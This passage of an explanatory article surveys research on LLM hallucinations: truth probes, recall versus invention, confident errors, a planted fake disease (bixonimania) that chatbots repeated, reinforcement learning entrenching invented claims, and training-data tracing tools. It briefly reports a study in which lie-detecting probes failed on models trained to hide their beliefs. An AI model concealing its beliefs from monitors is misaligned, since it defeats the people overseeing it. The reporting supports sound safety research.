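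Another method, by Burns and colleagues (2022), avoids labels by using pairs such as "Turing died in Wilmslow" and "Turing did not die in Wilmslow". If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the two sentences, training minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first part is small if the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe that detects truth can meet both conditions, but so can one that detects negation. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one gets a perfect score of 0. Levinstein and Herrmann found a probe that came close to this in one layer of LLaMA 30B. Its average output was 0.99 for the positive sentences and 0.01 for the negated ones, and it was right 57% of the time. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the adjustment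 didn't work on these sentences.

In 2024, *Truth is Universal*, one of several replies, addressed the failure on negated statements. It reported a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. This answers the objection about "not", but it doesn't rule out every alternative on Levinstein and Herrmann's list. The classifier could still be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed, since simple true statements tend to be.

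A second objection is that even an accurate probe may extract information that has no effect on the model's answers. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. His forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. To show that a model uses the information a probe extracts, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

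The interventions on Batkin and on unknown songs did this for recognition of a name. For truth, the results are mixed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes detected hallucinations but that steering the activations didn't correct them. But Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* that steering along their probes' directions reliably changed what models did. They applied four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Large models did well on accuracy and use, and moderately on coherence, meaning whether the verdicts fit together logically. The fourth criterion, uniformity across subjects, depended on training the probes on varied data.

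Probes can fail badly in new conditions. Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models that had learnt in training to hide what they believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Lying also differs from inventing, because a model that lies about where someone died has the right town available, while one that invents an answer may have no town available.

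A probe with only two classes must label this last case "true" or "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing methods rely on flawed assumptions and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

### Whether recall and invention are the same process

Although a model generates every answer token by token, the experiments on Batkin and the unknown songs are evidence that recall and invention are not the same process throughout. Saynova and colleagues found further evidence when they looked at which layers mattered for each kind of completion. Exact recall depended most on MLP layers in the middle of the model, while late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical for guesses and for completions based on cues, such as a Swedish-sounding name.

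Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the answer to their title question, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, depends on the kind of error. They gave two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Earlier research had shown that a model typically recalls such a fact in three stages. Early layers gather information about the person at the name's position in the prompt, middle layers pass it to the end of the prompt, and late layers pick out the fact needed.

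For each wrong answer, they blocked the second stage and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because it depended strongly on the person. Otherwise, they called it unassociated. Saying that Obama was born in Chicago is an associated error, since his name and the city often occur together. An example of an unassociated error is saying that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland.

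Inside the models, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The name produced activations of similar strength, and about as much information passed from the name to the end of the prompt. With unassociated errors, less information passed along, and the activations at the end of the prompt resembled one another, as if the model were responding mainly to the wording of the question. Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. They also tried two signals that don't require a probe. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

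| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Token probability and page views were no better than guessing at detecting associated errors. The best probe did somewhat better, scoring 0.69. The two processes therefore aren't identical even here, but that score is too low to rely on. A single average across all errors can hide this weakness, because 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated.

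Associated errors make up a larger share of Llama's errors when the subject is famous. Among the subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most, the figures were 34% and 14%. Probes should therefore work best on obscure people, and users who mostly ask about famous people will see more of the errors that probes miss. Even for famous people, most of Llama's errors were the unassociated kind, which probes can detect.

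Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. That fits the Karpathy case well, and also GPT-3's claim that John Prescott was born in Hull. In both, a model invented an answer by recalling a real association and applying it to a question about something else.

The study's categories don't quite match the distinction between recalled and invented answers. The researchers didn't look at the training text, so associated errors could include both a legend that a model had learnt word for word and a false link it had made itself. They might also include a guess of "Stockholm" based on a Swedish name, although Saynova and colleagues would classify that as the use of a cue. The researchers put all correct answers in one group, including lucky guesses. They defined associated errors by blocking the flow of information from the name,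 so some of the similarity to correct answers was inevitable. They acknowledge this, and point out that separate interventions on the name and on the end of the prompt gave the same pattern.

Recall and invention are nearly the same process when a model recognises the person it is asked about but lacks the fact in question, but they differ when it doesn't recognise the person. The evidence comes only from small open models completing short factual prompts, and models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

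The same difference affects attempts to teach a model to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the new questions that had led to such errors.

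## Wrong answers that are stable and confident

The hardest wrong answers to catch are *high-certainty errors*, which a model gives with high probability and repeats when asked again. A model may make such an error because it learnt a falsehood in training, or because the wording of a prompt leads it away from a fact it learnt. Post-training can also reinforce something the model made up. Cheang and colleagues' best probe missed many errors in which Llama recognised a person but gave the wrong fact, and token probability detected these errors no better than guessing.

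### A disease invented in Gothenburg

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly made people's eyelids red and irritated. She wanted to see whether language models would repeat a diagnosis that was in no medical database. According to *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Το Βήμα, she chose a name ending in "mania" so that any doctor would recognise it as a fake.

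The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). Dnews' *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, lists some of the clues in the preprints. The team placed the lead author at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent Californian city, mentioned Starfleet Academy in the acknowledgements, and stated in the text that the whole article was made up. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

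Several chatbots described bixonimania as real anyway. Dnews gives these dates:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The two blog posts appear |
| 13 April | Microsoft's Copilot calls bixonimania an interesting and relatively rare condition; Google's Gemini blames blue light and recommends an eye doctor |
| 26 April | The first preprint appears |
| 27 April | Perplexity estimates that one person in 90,000 has it |
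| 6 May | The second preprint appears |

A model can't have learnt about bixonimania from text written after its training ended, and developers usually stop collecting text months before release. Copilot and Gemini gave their answers 29 days after the blog posts, so they probably relied on web searches. This is almost certain for Copilot, because Το Βήμα identifies it as the version built into Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Gemini could use Google Search, and its answer gave the same cause as the hoax, which it was unlikely to produce from the name alone. Perplexity is a search engine that composes answers from web pages.

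It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT recalled or invented its answers, because neither article gives an exact date or a version. Dnews reports that ChatGPT answered users who asked whether their symptoms matched bixonimania. Such a question already contains the name and the symptoms, so ChatGPT could have agreed even if it had never processed any text about the condition.

Copilot and Gemini gave the answers in the table before either preprint appeared, so two blog posts must have been enough to produce them. This timing also casts doubt on a common explanation of the hoax's success. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* places the chatbots' answers after the two fake studies and suggests that the studies' professional format made them look trustworthy. Osmanovic Thunström herself told a podcast that she was surprised by how much influence preprints, "academia's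 sort of tabloids", had.

In later answers, models may have recalled the hoax from training, since newer models could have learnt from text that included it. In March 2026 Perplexity still called bixonimania an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. Google told reporters that the earlier answers came from older models, which doesn't settle whether those models had learnt the falsehood or found it online. A tester could find out by turning off web search and describing only the symptoms. If the model still named bixonimania, it must have learnt the name in training.

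Tests of the model's confidence are little help in detecting false answers based on the bixonimania hoax. If the model's training text presented bixonimania as real, the model should give a high probability to the answer that it is real and repeat it when asked again, just as it does with a true fact. If the model found the hoax through search, the hoax text is in its input and makes an answer that agrees with it more likely.

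Looking up the condition in a medical database would have exposed the hoax, because Osmanovic Thunström had made sure that none listed it. Reading the preprints would also have exposed it. Counting publications would have been less reliable, because a since-retracted paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited the hoax as genuine research.

### Misconceptions in TruthfulQA

People were spreading falsehoods online long before anyone planted bixonimania. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a mistaken belief, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if a model gives it because it is likely in the training text. It contrasts this with GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), an error GPT-3 made because it had not learnt multiplication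 well enough.

The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Because "No comment" could count as a truthful answer, the researchers also counted answers that were both true and informative. On that measure, GPT-3 scored 21% and the person 87%.

Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that involve common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected this, because a larger model learns its training text more accurately, including the superstitions. Larger models did better on questions with the same sentence structure that didn't involve misconceptions, so it's unlikely that the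 phrasing alone caused the drop.

The 58% isn't an error rate for ordinary questions, because when writing the test, the researchers dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and they then added 380 without this check. The models tested are also old, and post-training has since reduced some common misconceptions. The test still shows why a stronger model isn't always a safer source. A weak model might name a different city each time someone asks where Harry Houdini died, while a stronger one that has learnt the legend that he died in a water tank will repeat it.

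Often, repeating the question wouldn't expose such an error, since the post-trained model in Liu's tests gave ten matching answers to many TruthfulQA questions. A probe may also fail if it has learnt to detect what people commonly believe. A user needs a source that investigated the claim, such as a hospital record or a biography that discusses the legend, because other websites may repeat the same story.

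### Errors on facts the model can recall

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and real Google searches from Natural Questions.

To test what a model knew, the researchers gave it three worked examples and had it answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers contained the reference answer, they counted the fact as known. If none did, they attributed the error to ignorance. They set aside questions with mixed results, which were about 3 to 5% of the total according to *HACK*, a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers. By this test, the models knew about two-thirds of the answers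 on TriviaQA and a third on Natural Questions.

Six right answers are good evidence that a model can produce a fact, but they don't prove that the model recalled it. A model that answers "Stockholm" whenever it is asked where a Swedish botanist died would pass the test for every botanist who died there.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with different text in front of them. The ranges in the table cover the three models:

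| Text added before the question | Known facts answered wrongly, TriviaQA | Known facts answered wrongly, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request in the voice of a made-up character | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| A story with typos about a weak student who needs only half marks | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three example questions with false answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

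Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The instruction itself probably didn't make Llama less accurate. The first three kinds of prompt also had only one worked example, while the original prompt had three, which may explain some of the errors.

Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by starting the prompt with another instruction, which told the model to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2% of those caused by ignorance. The instruction is almost the same as the one in the first row of the table, and other wordings worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from just changing the prompt. But the difference between the two kinds of error is clear, and it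 makes sense because no instruction can supply a fact the model never learnt.

*HACK* reports a similar difference when researchers changed the models' activations instead of the prompt. They computed the average activations for right and wrong answers, then shifted the model's activations in the direction from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average. On TriviaQA, this fixed 13 to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5 to 7% of the other errors.

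### How often such errors are also confident

An error on a known fact might still come with low confidence, which would warn the user. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, therefore measured how certain models were when they made these errors. They used the story about the weak student and a second prompt written in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. They measured certainty in three ways:

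- the probability of the first token of the answer;
- the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's;
- semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty.

They then needed a threshold above which an answer counted as certain, and set it using equal numbers of wrong and right answers. For a possible threshold $t$, let $W(t)$ be the number of wrong answers with a certainty above $t$, and $R(t)$ the number of right answers with a certainty below it. They chose

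$$T^* = \arg\min_t\, [W(t) + R(t)]$$

The threshold is the value that gives the smallest combined number of high-certainty wrong answers and low-certainty right answers. Suppose five right answers have first-token probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five wrong ones have 0.85, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.65 leaves one wrong answer above it and one right answer below it, and no other threshold does better. One of the five wrong answers (20%) is therefore a high-certainty error.

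In the experiments, the model's certainty was above the threshold in 10% to 40% of the errors on known facts. *HACK* used more natural prompts, such as ordinary requests for help, and found a range of 9% to 43%. In those tests the models got about 4% to 11% of known facts wrong, so high-certainty errors affected about 0.3% to 5% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. These errors are uncommon, but a user who relies on a confidence score would see no warning of them.

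An answer can count as "certain" at a probability well below 100%. For the base version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, with the child's prompt, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors exceeded it. In the post-trained version, about a fifth exceeded 0.9, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Certainty in errors was about the same for Gemma 2 27B as for the 9B version, or slightly higher.

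The errors were also more consistent across prompts than expected by chance. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, base Mistral made high-certainty errors with both prompts on 28% of the TriviaQA questions where it made one with at least one prompt. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by about 5%.

The 2025 experiments also compared token probability, entropy and the variety of repeated answers as signals for when a model should abstain. All three let many errors through, and the variety of repeated answers generally did worst. If a wrong answer is the most probable one after a given prompt, repeating the prompt will usually produce it again.

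Rewording the question works better. In these studies, the model by definition answers the original prompt correctly six times out of six, so a user who removes the story and asks the plain question in a new conversation has a good chance of getting the right answer. The user still can't tell which of the two answers is right, but the disagreement is a reason to look it up. Asking another model may also help. *HACK* found an overlap of only 9 to 16% between the errors of paired models on facts that both knew.

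Probes caught more high-certainty errors than prompts or certainty measures did, and they improved a little further when such errors made up 65% of their training examples. These results look better than Cheang and colleagues' results on associated errors, but they may apply only to facts the model has learnt. The models in *HACK* had shown they could recall the right answer, whereas many of the errors Cheang and colleagues studied may have concerned facts the model lacked.

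### The right answer inside the model

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 500 PopQA questions each. When a model gave a wrong answer, they checked whether the first token of the right answer was detectable in its middle layers just before it began to write.

One way to read a model's middle layers is to convert their activations into token scores, which the model normally does only at its last layer. The right token counted as readable if its highest score across the middle layers beat the highest score of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind. For a question about Turing's birthplace, London would have to beat other people's birthplaces. The researchers repeated the check with two methods trained to read the activations, including a probe that they compared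 with a probe trained on random labels.

A substantial fraction of the wrong answers passed all these checks. The right token was readable, but another token had a higher score at the end. If $a$ is the right token, $b$ its strongest competitor and $z$ their final scores, the margin is

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

The model selects the right token only if the margin is positive. At a temperature of 1, a margin of −0.7 makes the competitor about twice as likely as the right token, and a margin of −3 makes it about 20 times as likely. At −3, a user who sees only the token probabilities would mistake the wrong answer for a confident recollection.

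Ruscio and Thompson then increased the score of the right token. Each token has its own direction $u$ in the model's internal space, and the more the final activations $h$ point that way, the higher the token's score. They replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h + (T - \pi)\,u_a$$

where $\pi$ is how far $h$ already pointed towards the right token and $T$ is a typical value from the model's correct answers. In most of the models this was enough to make the right token win in the majority of failures. When it wasn't, the competitor usually stayed ahead. The directions for two tokens can overlap, so pushing towards one may also raise the other.

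The advantage that common tokens start with does not seem to explain why a model prefers a well-known city to a small town. When the researchers removed the direction associated with word frequency, the right answer seldom won. Copying activations from a prompt that had worked into one that had failed increased support for the right token. This agrees with Simhi and colleagues' finding that a model can produce a fact after one prompt and miss it after another.

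Most full answers stayed wrong even after the first token was corrected. A model that starts with "Wil", for example, could still continue to "Wilton" instead of "Wilmslow". A "readable" answer isn't necessarily a fact the model learnt, since a cue such as a Swedish name could also raise the right town's score. The researchers say their results are about decodability, not knowledge.

An earlier version of the paper processed the final activations incorrectly, which distorted several numbers and one conclusion. The researchers have corrected this. A user can't apply their method to an unknown fact, because measuring the margin or making the change requires knowing the right answer first. A user is better off rewording the question or consulting a source.

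### Inventions reinforced in post-training

Post-training can also make a model more likely to repeat its own inventions. In reinforcement learning, models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a question whose right answer is Mount Everest. The model suggests in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona, then withdraws this and answers correctly. Training rewards the whole text, including the claim about Arizona.

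They used a common method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at a question and training compares their rewards. In the usual version, an attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Training makes every token in an attempt with a positive weight more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to say where a botanist died. If two are right, each of those has a weight of about 1.7. If six are right, each has a weight of about 0.6. A false remark in a rare successful attempt therefore gets a stronger push.

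Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families in this way, using 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and, separately, the same number about stories from the QuALITY reading test. They first gave the models extra training on the stories, which they treated as new to the models. GPT-4.1-mini then checked the reasoning that led to right answers against the stories or web pages. Depending on the model and dataset, 27 to 55% of the sentences in that reasoning contained a false claim.

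To see whether a model had memorised a false claim, the researchers turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim and three plausible alternatives as options. They put this question to versions of the model saved at different points in training. If the model generated claim $h$ at point $p$, its memorisation score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

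Here $a$ is 1 if the saved version $M_j$ chose the false claim and 0 if it didn't, and $T$ is the end of training. If a model didn't choose a claim at first but chose it in three of the four later versions, the score would be 0.75. The researchers saved eight versions during training and also tested the starting model.

On average, models chose false claims from rewarded reasoning 4.83 percentage points more often after generating them. The increase was only 0.17 points for false claims from the models' reasoning about questions that weren't used in training. All six models showed the effect on both datasets, and it was larger on the stories (5.66 points) than on TriviaQA (4.01).

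Retracting a claim made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted claims never differed by more than 0.18 points. Memorisation was generally strongest on questions that the model rarely got right, as expected from the GRPO weights. The models also became less likely to abstain on questions about the rewarded claims, by 7.23% on average.

An increase of about five points is small for any one claim, and Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that their test doesn't measure how often a model would make these claims unprompted. The alternatives were distractors, so the scores show a growing preference for one falsehood over other options, not necessarily over the truth. As a second check, they tracked the probability of the false claims given the original question. It rose sharply right after the training step that rewarded those claims and stayed higher, while the probability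 of claims from the other questions didn't rise comparably.

If a model invents an answer during training, such as the name of a town, and happens to earn a reward for it, that answer becomes more like a recalled one. Its probability goes up, so repeated answers should vary less, and the model is less likely to respond "I don't know". A probe that detects whether a model is drawing on stored associations might also mistake the answer for a fact, although this is an inference from how such probes work.

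Rewording the question helps less here than it does for a fact the model has learnt, because the weights may not contain the right answer. A developer could compare the model with a version saved before reinforcement learning and look for claims that have become much more likely. Ordinary users don't have the earlier version, so they have to check the claim against an outside source, such as an obituary or a parish register.

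## Tracing an answer to its source text

A search of a model's training text may show whether the model recalled its answer. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released a tool that does this search within seconds for its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. For OLMo 2 32B, the largest model it supported at launch, the tool searches the entire training text of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples from post-training.

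### How OLMoTrace finds matches

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. This puts all the places where "Turing died in" begins next to each other. The tool finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps. If the training text doesn't contain the whole phrase, the search ends where the phrase would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. A single search is therefore enough to find the longest match from a given starting point in the answer.

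Suppose a model's answer includes the sentence "Turing died in Wilmslow." The tool then works through five steps:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest passage that occurs word for word in the training text. A passage can't continue past a full stop or begin or end in the middle of a word, and the tool drops any passage that lies inside a longer one. If some document contains the whole sentence, the sentence is a single match.
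2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. To rank them, it multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training text and prefers the lowest products. "Wilmslow" is rare, so the sentence about Turing gets a very low product. "At the age of" gets a much higher one and will usually drop out.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
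4. It merges overlapping passages into one highlight.
5. It ranks the documents with a standard keyword score that compares them with the question and the answer, and colours the highlights by relevance.

The user sees the answer with some passages highlighted and a panel of training documents beside it. The user can click a highlight to show only the documents that contain that passage, then open a longer extract and often find the address of the original web page. The search took 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about 460 tokens.

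### What a match can show

In an example from Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found ten documents with the same sentence. The tool displays at most ten, so there may be more. A user who opens the documents and finds that they come from reliable sources has good reason to believe the claim.

A match can also help explain a false answer. OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining text stopped in December 2022. The tool found the same cutoff date in the post-training examples, so the model had probably recalled a falsehood, as models do when they repeat the legend about Houdini. Ai2 removed such dates from the examples for the 32B model.

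However, Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. Many phrases match by coincidence. If a model invents the answer "She died in Stockholm" for an obscure botanist, the tool can find "died in Stockholm" in documents about other people.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), Simon Willison describes running into this problem when he tried the tool with a newer model. He asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and its reasoning falsely described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. The tool highlighted the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which it had found in a document about a man called Matt Hall. None of the documents it displayed were about Willison. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant in 63% of 98 conversations.

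Merging can make a match look stronger than it is. Suppose one document contains "Turing died in his bed" and another contains "Jones died in Wilmslow". "Turing died in" and "died in Wilmslow" are then overlapping matches. If the answer is longer than 20 tokens, the tool can keep both, and it would then highlight "Turing died in Wilmslow" as one passage, though neither document contains that claim. Ai2 explains that some highlights combine matches from several documents, which a user can discover by opening the documents.

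### Facts without a matching passage

A missing match doesn't prove that the model invented the answer. Turing's encyclopedia entry, for example, gives the place of his death in brackets after his name, without the words "died in". A model can learn where he died from that entry and say so in a sentence that appears nowhere in the training text.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of seven tokens, which seldom included a renamed variable. It did far worse on pieces longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing a sentence breaks up its match with the source in the same way.

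A model may also combine facts from different documents. One might mention that a botanist died at her sister's house, and another that the sister lived in Lund. If the model says the botanist died in Lund, its answer is neither clearly recalled nor clearly invented, because no document states it but the two together support it.

### Influence functions

*Influence functions* are a way to trace an answer without relying on shared wording. They estimate how much the model's error on an answer would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. If $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the answer and $L$ the error, the score is

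$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction of weight change that would raise the error on $z$ fastest. If two texts have similar gradients, a weight change that helps the model predict one also helps with the other. $H$, the Hessian, describes how the error curves around the trained weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights being easier to shift than others. Without that correction, in a model with only two weights, an example with the gradient (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 for an answer with the gradient (0.6, 0.8), and an example with the gradient (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.

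The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, which still require a lot of computing resources. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that storing the gradient for a single question takes as much memory as the whole model.

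To save computation, researchers also score only a sample of the training text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of which kinds of writing support a model's social reasoning. The team scored about 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data. That is enough to compare fiction with technical manuals, but if only one document mentioned where a botanist died, the sample would have roughly a 1 in 220 chance of including it.

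*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the method on facts whose source sentences they had identified. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and checked which of 3,221 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, it had learnt. Each fact linked two names that occurred together at least ten times in the text. To count as having learnt a fact, the model had to rank the right answer above the other options, typically about 30, in three different wordings. It did so for about 660 facts.

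They then removed the sentences that mentioned both names, and those that mentioned only one unless that name was too common, and trained a second model on the rest. It failed on 261 of the facts the first model had learnt but still got about 400 right, too many to explain by chance. The filter may have missed some sentences, such as those with an unusual form of a name. The second model may also have worked out some answers without any text that stated them, using related facts or which answers were common.

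For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the researchers checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. With the method most consistent across their experiments, only 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Others contained a phrase like "capital of" but named a different country or none at all. Very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", also scored highly, probably because of how the researchers scaled the scores.

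Some of these sentences may have contributed to the answer, since a model learns about Paris from every sentence that mentions it. If so, there may be no single source to find. But a user who wants to know whether any document states where Turing died needs the sentences with both names, and these are rare. In the dataset used by *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), an average of 2.5 out of 19.6 million sentences stated each fact. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, that study found ordinary keyword search better than influence functions at retrieving such sentences. Their own results come from models no larger than GPT-2 medium, each trained only once, so larger models may behave differently.

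### Who publishes training text

Both methods require the training text, which few developers release. Ai2 publishes it for the Olmo models, and Willison names two other projects that do the same, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus. Many other "open" models include their weights but not their training text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5's training data only in general terms, as public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Nobody outside OpenAI can search that text to check whether GPT-5 recalled a particular answer.

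Models recall well-documented facts more reliably, so searching the training text of an open model such as Olmo can suggest which answers another model is likely to have learnt. The search can't show what the other model's training text contained.

### Answers with links

Many assistants avoid the problem by searching the web and linking their answers to the pages they found. But the model can still answer from its weights. Suppose it correctly answers that Turing died in Wilmslow and links to a page about his mathematics that doesn't mention his death. The model may have recalled the answer, but a reader who followed the link would find no support for it.

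In 2026, three groups measured how often this happens in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test with SimpleQA questions by Oumi, a start-up that makes software for checking claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used more than 3,000 health questions.

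| Study | When | Questions | Claims with support | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches | 89% | The cited pages |
| Webb | Early 2026 | SimpleQA | 67% | The passages that the links pointed to |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Health | 57% of claims with a citation | The cited pages |

The figures differ too much to give a single error rate, as do the questions and the methods of checking. Oumi compared each claim only with the passage that a link pointed to, so it would have counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. All three groups used programs to judge the claims. Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements by hand and disagreed with 19. In 16 of those, the program had missed support for the claim, so they raised their estimate to 57%. They also found that a further 21% of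 all statements were factual claims with no citation.

In Xu and colleagues' sample, the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%, at least in the text that the researchers could retrieve. Systems from 2025 may have been worse. In an evaluation from that year that Xu and colleagues cite, 50% to 90% of statements from several models with web access lacked full support.

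A supported answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health answers against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between accuracy and support from the cited pages. In Oumi's test, 91% of the overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The unsupported claims could be recalled facts, inventions or details from a page the overview didn't cite. Webb points out that nobody outside Google knows exactly what text the model received.

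Oumi also compared overviews from before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2026, reports that correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's breakdown shows that these are shares of all the overviews compared, including wrong ones. Among the correct ones, the share rose from about 42% to about 60%. The comparison rests on 158 questions, a small part of the 4,326 searches the article mentions, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

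Following the links can still reveal an error. In one case, the overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of its three sources, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was vague, and a Wikipedia page gave both years, so a reader who opened that page would have noticed the conflict. In another case, the overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it cited the organisation's own website, which listed him.

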